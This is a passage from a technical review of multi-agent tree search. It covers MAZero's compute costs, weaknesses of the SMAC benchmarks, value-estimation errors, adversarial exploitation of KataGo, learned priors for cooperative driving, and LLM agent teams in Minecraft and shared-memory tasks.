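In MAZero, one simulation for a team of ten takes 23 network calls, because it calls the communication, reward and value networks once each and the dynamics and policy networks once per agent. A decision with 100 simulations takes 2,300 calls, plus 21 to set up the root, whereas ten agents acting without search need 20. The networks are small and a graphics processor can handle the ten agents together, but each simulation has to wait for the previous one to update the tree.

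Training multiplies this computation. Stored search results go out of date as the network improves, so MAZero repeats the search on old positions with a recent copy of the network. Each training update uses 256 stretches of play with six positions each. If MAZero searches all of them again, one update takes 1,536 searches, or 153,600 simulations, whereas QMIX and MAPPO train without search.

In Liu and colleagues' plots of win rate against running time on six maps, MAZero did better than MAMBA for the same number of hours. They attribute this to MAZero learning directly from stored search results, while MAMBA spends time generating imagined play to train on. The plots run to about 8 hours on the easiest map and 30 hours on 2c_vs_64zg and 5m_vs_6m. *MAZero*, the code repository by Liu, Ye and colleagues, includes a training script for one Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

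The paper has no such plot for the model-free methods, so its evidence that MAZero learns faster than QMIX or MAPPO is measured in steps of play, not hours. Whether steps or hours matter more depends on how long a step takes. Suppose a search method needs a fifth as many steps as a model-free method but computes for 0.2 seconds per step instead of 0.01. The search method finishes first only if the environment itself takes more than about 0.04 seconds per step, which is usually true of a physical robot but not of a fast simulator.

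The successors add little information about computation. *MALinZero* reports needing a similar amount to MAZero but doesn't give the hours. The other team searches took from 11 milliseconds per decision for Rivière's trained drones to 180 seconds for joint search in Hanabi.

### What the StarCraft tests measure

Every game on a SMAC map starts with the same units in much the same places. The *SMACv2* paper showed that this makes many maps easier than they look. A policy that received only the current time step, and so could only replay a memorised sequence of moves, still won a fair share of games on many of them.

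SMAC's fixed starting conditions are a particular weakness when testing tree search. MAZero's optimistic values depend on a good path working again once it has been found, which fixed starting conditions make true. A high win rate on SMAC can therefore come from finding one good opening and repeating it.

SMACv2 draws new unit types and start positions for every game and changes how far units can see and shoot, so a memorised sequence of actions fails. The randomness enters mainly at the start, and a deterministic model can still predict the rest of the battle fairly well, so SMACv2 tests generalisation more than planning under uncertainty.

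Hamrick and colleagues have some evidence on whether search helps with unfamiliar starts. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of the simplified Pacman and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes.

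WhiRL's *SMAC*, the code page of the group that maintains the benchmark, warns that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. The original SMAC results used version 4.6.2, not 4.10. Copying a win rate from one paper's table into another can mislead if the papers used different versions.

Short training budgets can also favour methods tuned for them. Liu and colleagues trained for only 50,000 steps on three of the four easy maps. In their settings for QMIX, QPLEX and CDS, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. If the share falls evenly, these agents still acted randomly more than half the time midway through training on those maps. The comparison shows that MAZero learns quickly from little play, but it is a poor guide to how the methods rank with longer training.

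MAZero's main comparison uses ten training runs per method and its successors' use three, which limits what the papers can show. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two methods must be about 23 points to pass a standard significance test with three runs per method, and about 9 points with ten. The near-doubling of win rates on SMACv2 may well pass such a test, but differences of a few points between the tree-search methods cannot. Each evaluation also covers only 32 games, which adds an error of about 5 points when the true win rate is 90%.

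MAZero has one published test on another team game, a Google Research Football drill in which attackers pass and shoot against a goalkeeper. After 2 million steps, MAZero scored in 62% of attempts, compared with 43% for CDS, 29% for RODE and 0% for QMIX. After 500,000 steps, the difference between MAZero's 12% and CDS's 7% was within the variation between runs.

Independent reruns are scarce. The closest is the rerun of MAZero that Tang's group did for comparison with MALinZero, but the group was testing a competitor and gave MAZero fewer sampled joint actions than its developers had. The *NonZero* paper by Tang and colleagues repeats the MatGame baseline scores from the MALinZero paper, so the two papers provide only one rerun. No outside group appears to have rerun MALinZero or NonZero.

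### Value errors on rarely played moves

AlphaZero's value network trains mostly on positions reached by the program's own moves, so its estimates are less reliable after moves the program seldom plays.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search with five simulations evaluates each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This search did much worse than the policy network alone.

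Errors in value estimates can make choosing the highest-valued action less reliable than following the policy network. Suppose the best of five actions is worth 0.8 and the network estimates it correctly. The other four are worth 0.6, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of the four then has a 16% chance of looking better than the best action, and at least one does in about half of all positions. A policy network that gives the best action a probability of 0.9 chooses correctly far more often.

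Teams have many more seldom-played actions. With eight agents and ten actions each, there are 72 ways to change a single agent's action, and a search that evaluated all of them with errors like these would almost certainly find one that wrongly looked better.

In 2023, Grupen and colleagues found a related conflict in AlphaZero, whose policy and value predictions contradicted each other in many positions. The value network also generalised poorly, even where the policy played an optimal strategy. They changed the training to align the two outputs, which reduced the disagreement by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%.

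A learned model has the same weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2023) found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for policies that differ from the one that collected its training data. They then ran the search with the trained prior and with a uniform one, using both the learned model and the true rules. Extra simulations quickly made up for the missing prior when the search used the true rules, but did so much more slowly when it used the learned model. They suggest that the prior also keeps the search away from regions where the model is wrong.

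This is a problem for teams stuck on a suboptimal joint action. If two agents have played (B, B) in the climbing game for most of training, the reward network has seen few examples of the better joint action, (A, A). A strong prior keeps the search at (B, B), but weakening it makes the search rely on the model's least reliable predictions. MALinZero and NonZero are more exposed to model errors than MAZero because both evaluate joint actions that the prior did not sample. Neither paper measures the model's accuracy on those joint actions.

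### Opponents that exploit blind spots

Errors that a search never corrects can go unnoticed until an opponent looks for them. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. The program did this by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture, though it did not play Go well in general. Strong human players learned the same tactic and used it without a computer's help.

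More search did not remove the weakness, because the network's evaluations of this type of position were wrong throughout the relevant part of the tree. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same attack.

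In SMAC, a cooperating team fights enemy units that follow the game's built-in script and do not adapt. Even a 100% win rate therefore does not show how well a searched policy would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Cooperative driving

Cars that merge or pass each other on a narrow road have to plan around one another, often without communicating. *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner, 2020) adds a learned prior to a search that plans for up to eight vehicles. Each vehicle chooses a change in speed and a sideways shift, both from a continuous range, and the search maximises the vehicles' combined reward.

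The prior came from the search itself.

1. Kurzer and colleagues solved 15 simulated traffic scenarios 85 times each with plain search, varying the start positions, speeds and road width. This gave about 1.3 million example actions.
2. A neural network learned to predict where the good actions lay, as a mixture of two or three bell curves for each vehicle.
3. During planning, the search drew its actions at the root from this mixture instead of uniformly.

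The table gives the share of runs without a collision, using two bell curves.

| Scenario | Method | 100 iterations | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | plain search | 50% | 59% | 69% | 78% |
| | with learned prior | 67% | 76% | 80% | 79% |
| Scenario 11 | plain search | 0% | 5% | 49% | 70% |
| | with learned prior | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenario 7 (merging) | plain search | 18% | 37% | 70% | 97% |
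| | with learned prior | 32% | 52% | 32% | 38% |

The prior helped most when there was little time to search, and its average advantage had almost vanished by 8,000 iterations. In the merging scenario, it did harm that more search did not undo. A car there can merge ahead of two other vehicles, between them or behind them. A prior with three bell curves did better than one with two, reaching 84% at 1,000 iterations, but it also fell to 42% at 8,000.

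A likely cause is that learned draws entirely replaced uniform ones at the root. If the mixture gives the right gap almost no probability, the search rarely tries it, even with more iterations. Rivière's method avoids this by drawing half of its new children at random. Why the success rate fell as the search grew, instead of levelling off, remains unexplained.

One network call took less than 5 milliseconds, which is negligible if the network is called only at the root. Calling it at each of 500 new nodes could take up to 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. Kurzer and colleagues trained and tested on the same 15 scenarios, so the results do not show how the prior would perform in unfamiliar traffic or on real roads.

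### Language models as teammates

A language model could in principle fill both roles of AlphaZero's network by proposing a few joint plans with probabilities and rating the situations they lead to. However, the most striking team result with language models in 2026 did not use tree search.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Each agent wrote a short program to control its player, ran it, read the text that came back and wrote the next one. The agents coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs, 229 chat messages and 605 deaths. The only planning algorithm the paper describes is a standard plugin that finds walking routes.

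Agents used chat to solve problems that are hard for team searches. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another answered with a different plan. A third replied "Copy that!", and the roles settled quickly. Later, the dragon got stuck, and it would reset only if all four players left its part of the world. Any method that changes one or two agents at a time fails on this kind of coordination problem. All four left within six minutes by jumping to their deaths, which returned them to their beds.

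Cost helps explain why the run did not use a tree. The run took about 24,000 model calls and cost about $520 at list price, or roughly 2 cents per call. A search with 100 simulations per decision and one call per simulation would have cost around $52,000. It would also have needed a way to predict what a program would do before running it, and 22% of the programs ended in an error.

The run is weak evidence about teamwork. It was a single attempt on Easy difficulty, the model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and the control software revealed blocks hidden behind solid rock. A single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made game tools had also defeated the dragon in September 2026, so the task does not require a team.

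*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) used a more controlled experiment to measure how much success depends on a shared channel. Pairs of agents worked on tasks in which each needed something from the other. Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials with a shared memory and in none of 50 with private memories. In a second implementation, the counts were 47 and 0. The agents wrote notes in every trial under both conditions, but could not read their partners' notes when memories were private.

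Those successes also depended on the instructions, because an added sentence affected whether agents checked the shared memory again after their first step. All of them checked it at that step, when it was still empty, and the partner's first note typically arrived one step later. Pairs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in at most one of 50 trials even with a shared memory, mostly because the partner never wrote anything.
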